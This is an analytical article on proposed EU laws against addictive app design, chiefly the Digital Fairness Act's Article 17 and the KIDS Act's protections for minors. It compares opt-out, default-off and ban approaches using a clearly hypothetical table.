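The two laws proposed in autumn 2026 would make the Commission's task easier by naming such features. *From Buzzword to Legal Category* (Fernandes and Palumbo, 2026) describes them as the first EU legislative texts to use the term "addictive design" in their operative provisions.

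The Commission published the Digital Fairness Act on 11 November. It would replace the EU's directive on unfair commercial practices and apply to businesses dealing with consumers online and offline. In *Assessing the EU Digital Fairness Act and Its Promise of Consumer Protection*, Sibony, Esposito and colleagues (2026) explain that continuing to use a service would count as a "transactional decision" under Article 3(3). Consumer law largely protects people from being misled or pressured into such decisions, so if watching another video is one of them, an app can treat its users unfairly without selling them anything.

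Article 17 covers features that can encourage compulsive or excessive use. It names autoplay, uninterrupted scrolling, engagement streaks (such as rewards for using an app every day) and certain interactions with AI, according to *The EU Promises Digital Fairness* (Domínguez de Olazábal, 2026). Companies could keep these features on but would largely have to let users turn them off. The Commission considered turning attention-maximising features off by default for everyone but rejected the idea, partly because it might disrupt business models and the consumer's experience.

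Osborne Clarke's *Digital Regulation* describes an earlier public consultation that also floated letting people choose the criteria behind their recommendations, which would have given them a choice of ranking objective. An off switch for scrolling and autoplay changes how users get the next item, but the platform still decides what that item is.

Other parts of the proposal would limit how far a company could obstruct use of the off switch. Article 10 would prohibit manipulative interfaces generally, and an annex would ban ten practices, including making it deliberately complicated to refuse and repeatedly trying to make people reverse a decision. Article 29 would ban any conduct, including interface design, that undermines compliance with the new digital rules. A company might therefore break the law by placing a working off switch seven menus deep.

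The Commission could impose fines of up to 6% of worldwide turnover for large cross-border infringements, according to EU Internet Law & Policy Blog. The rules would apply 12 months after the act enters into force. Parliament and the member states' governments must first agree on the act, and either could change Article 17.

The Commission estimates in its impact assessment that the act's measures could prevent €13.7 billion of harm to consumers a year, including the value of lost time. Kitson (2026) reports an older official figure of €10.3 billion for yearly losses from problematic digital practices in *EU to make addictive app features easier to switch off*. Neither figure isolates the harm from endless feeds, since the act also covers subscriptions, influencers and hidden prices. Lost time is especially hard to value here, because whether an hour of scrolling is a loss depends on whether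 the person meant to spend it that way.

### Stricter rules for minors

The KIDS Act, which the Commission proposed on 17 September, goes further. Article 9 would prohibit social media and video platforms from using designs "intended or likely" to get minors to use the platforms compulsively or too much. According to Galissaire, the designs it identifies are autoplay and endless feeds without meaningful breaks, notifications meant to pull minors back, rewards for posting or livestreaming, and mechanisms that take benefits away from users who don't return regularly.

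The phrase "intended or likely" gives regulators two ways to prove a breach. They might establish intention with an internal document in which designers discuss keeping teenagers online. To establish likelihood, they need evidence about a feature's effects, ideally from an experiment that switched it off for a random group.

The proposal would also require platforms to stop using implicit engagement signals when recommending content to minors, according to Rijo (2026) in *EU KIDS Act sets 6-month deadline to disable existing under-15 accounts*. Implicit signals are things people reveal without meaning to, such as how long they pause on a video. Removing them would address the worry that a feed learns most from fast, impulsive reactions. But if regulators count replies as explicit signals, a platform could still rank posts by predicted replies and so favour provocative claims over pleasant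 photographs.

The EU's proposed Kids Act would generally bar children under 13 from having their own social media accounts. Those aged 13 and 14 would need a restricted account that a parent sets up and supervises, with a limit of one hour a day (Stanciuc, 2026, *EU proposes Kids Act banning social media for under-13s*). To have a large effect, the limit would need to be much harder to get round than TikTok's own 60-minute prompt. From 15, teenagers could open accounts by themselves and would keep the design protections until they turned 18.

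These protections would apply unless the platform had established through age assurance that the user was an adult. Adults whose age hadn't been established would also get a feed with breaks, so the KIDS Act might partly create the default that the Commission decided not to put in the Digital Fairness Act. This could affect many adults, depending on how platforms checked age. If a platform could estimate age from a user's activity, it could restore an adult's endless feed without the user doing anything.

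Members of the European Parliament have similarly called for a ban on the most harmful addictive practices and for other features, including infinite scrolling and autoplay, to be off by default for minors, according to the Parliament's *Children should be at least 16 to access social media, say MEPs*. This call is not legally binding. The KIDS Act is still at an early stage, and the Commission is gathering feedback on its proposal.

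### National and state laws

On 2 November 2026, Barbara Kathmann, a Dutch member of parliament for the party Pro, submitted a bill that would class manipulative design on social media, games, dating apps and chatbots as an unfair commercial practice, which Dutch consumer law already prohibits. She doesn't want to wait for the EU to act. She compared platforms to an unsafe doll, which regulators would take off the market until the maker had fixed it.

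Gore-Langton reports that Kathmann would prefer an EU law and hopes a Dutch law will bring one about sooner. She is working with politicians in seven other countries. If the Digital Fairness Act passes, though, it might limit what her bill can do, because one aim of replacing the old directive with a single regulation is to stop member states from adding their own requirements.

Some American states have regulated how feeds rank posts instead of regulating endless scrolling. California and New York passed laws in 2024 that stop platforms from giving minors an "addictive feed" without a parent's consent. Both laws define this broadly as a feed that selects or orders posts using data about the user or the user's device. A chronological feed of followed accounts could comply even if it never ended, so these laws are closer to the DSA's requirement to offer a feed without profiling than to a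 cap. Unlike the DSA, they make such a feed the default for minors and require a parent's consent to change it.

NetChoice, a trade group whose members include Meta and Google, challenged California's law as a violation of free speech. In September 2025, in NetChoice v. Bonta, a federal appeals court declined to block the feed provisions at that stage because the group had not shown that they were unconstitutional in general. The court did block a requirement to hide like counts from minors by default. Under the decision, individual companies can still argue that the law is unconstitutional as applied to their own feeds. New York's law could not take effect until the state's attorney general issued detailed rules, and her office published a draft in September 2025.

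### Whether addictive design is a real category

The technology think tank ITIF (2026) rejects the Commission's claim that these features are addictive. Patrick Grady, who leads its European technology policy work, says that social media addiction is not a recognised disorder and that the Commission cites no clinical evidence that the features cause addiction. He argues that the Commission confuses addiction with attention, and that a test based on "excessive" use could apply to books and television.

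Grady is right that "addictive" suggests a medical diagnosis that regulators have not made. The Commission gives grounds for this objection when it interviews addiction experts and describes what happens to users' brains. But the proposed laws refer to compulsive or excessive use, which doesn't have to involve a disorder. Someone can regularly scroll for an hour longer than they meant to without being ill. The relevant evidence would be experiments on whether a feature makes people act against their own plans. There are only a few, and most are small and were done on computers, so the case for regulating particular features is weaker than the Commission's language implies, though stronger than Grady allows.

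His comparison with books is more useful as a criticism of the word "excessive". A law that counted hours would treat someone who enjoyed reading a novel until three in the morning the same as someone who hated every minute after midnight. The comparison works less well for recommenders, because they can choose what to show next based on where a particular user paused, while a novel's chapters are fixed.

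Albert, Sax and Helberger (2026), in *Digital Fairness Act*, base their case on autonomy instead. They argue that manipulative and addictive design can systematically undermine autonomy and predictably follows from business models that depend on engagement. This argument doesn't require a clinical category, but it does require a way to distinguish use that people endorse from use that they don't. Time spent in the app can't distinguish the two, and none of the definitions proposed so far would clearly exempt someone who planned to spend an evening watching whatever came next.

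Industry groups make a different objection. DIGITALEUROPE's *Digital fairness* (2025) argues that existing law already addresses addictive features and that the EU should enforce it. Apple, Google and TikTok told the Commission much the same in its consultation, according to EPC's *The new EU Digital Fairness Act needs teeth*. The TikTok case, an attempt to enforce existing law against such features, is a test of this argument. TikTok can consistently say that the law is adequate and that it has complied. But if TikTok wins because the DSA is too vague to cover infinite scroll, the argument against a new law will look much weaker.

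### Opt-outs, defaults and bans

European Digital Rights (EDRi), a network of digital rights groups, asks in *Breaking the Extractive Digital Business Model* (2026) for features that encourage people to spend time or money to be off by default. EDRi would also presume that a design is unfair if it removes the cues that help people stop.

Domínguez de Olazábal, a policy adviser at EDRi, argues that the off switch in Article 17 leaves users to protect themselves from practices that companies design and test to hold their attention. She compares it to cookie banners, where companies made refusing so tedious that people came to resent the privacy rules, and she expects the same to happen with confusing scrolling controls. The bans on obstruction elsewhere in the act would help prevent this, but only if regulators enforce them.

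The evidence on defaults mostly supports her, since most people on MovieLens, TikTok and Instagram kept the default settings. An off switch that 2% of people use would do little for everyone else. TikTok's easily dismissed prompt shows that a default can fail too, but a feed that stops by default should be less likely to fail than a message.

The best argument for EDRi's position may be about incentives. If endless scrolling starts on, the platform gains when users can't find the switch. If it starts off, the platform gains when they can. Suppose that, of 1,000 adults, 400 would be better off with endless scrolling off and 600 with it on. The other numbers in this table are invented too:

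| Rule | Assumption | People with the setting that suits them |
|---|---|---|
| On, with an off switch | 5% of the 400 turn it off | 620 |
| Off, with an on switch | 90% of the 600 turn it on | 940 |
| Off, with constant prompts to turn it on | 90% of the 600 and half of the 400 turn it on | 740 |
| Complete ban | Nobody can turn it on | 400 |

With these figures, off by default does best even if the app keeps prompting people, and a ban does worst. The result depends on how many people want the feature off. If only 50 of the 1,000 did, the off switch would suit about 950 people, compared with 905 for off by default without constant prompts. Counting people also gives a mild inconvenience the same weight as a lost night's sleep, which makes bans look worse than they are if the people they protect have far more to lose. That is one reason to be stricter about minors.

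The Commission's consultation gives only limited guidance on what people want. About 72% of respondents wanted new binding rules, according to Agence Europe's *European citizens want Commission to take stronger action to regulate addictive designs*. Domínguez de Olazábal cites a finding that 58% of those who supported EU action on addictive design preferred features that consumers must opt into. If seven in ten respondents supported action, for example, that 58% would be only about four in ten of all respondents. People who answer a consultation also tend to care about the subject already.

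Adults who open an app to unwind and want it to choose what comes next can reasonably object to a ban on endless scrolling. If it were off by default, though, they would only have to turn it on once, provided the app remembered their choice. The Commission's worry about disrupting the consumer's experience therefore seems a weak reason to prefer an off switch. Its worry about business models is more substantial, because platforms that sell advertising could lose a good deal of revenue if many people never turned endless scrolling back on. But their leaving it off would also be some evidence that they had not wanted it very much.
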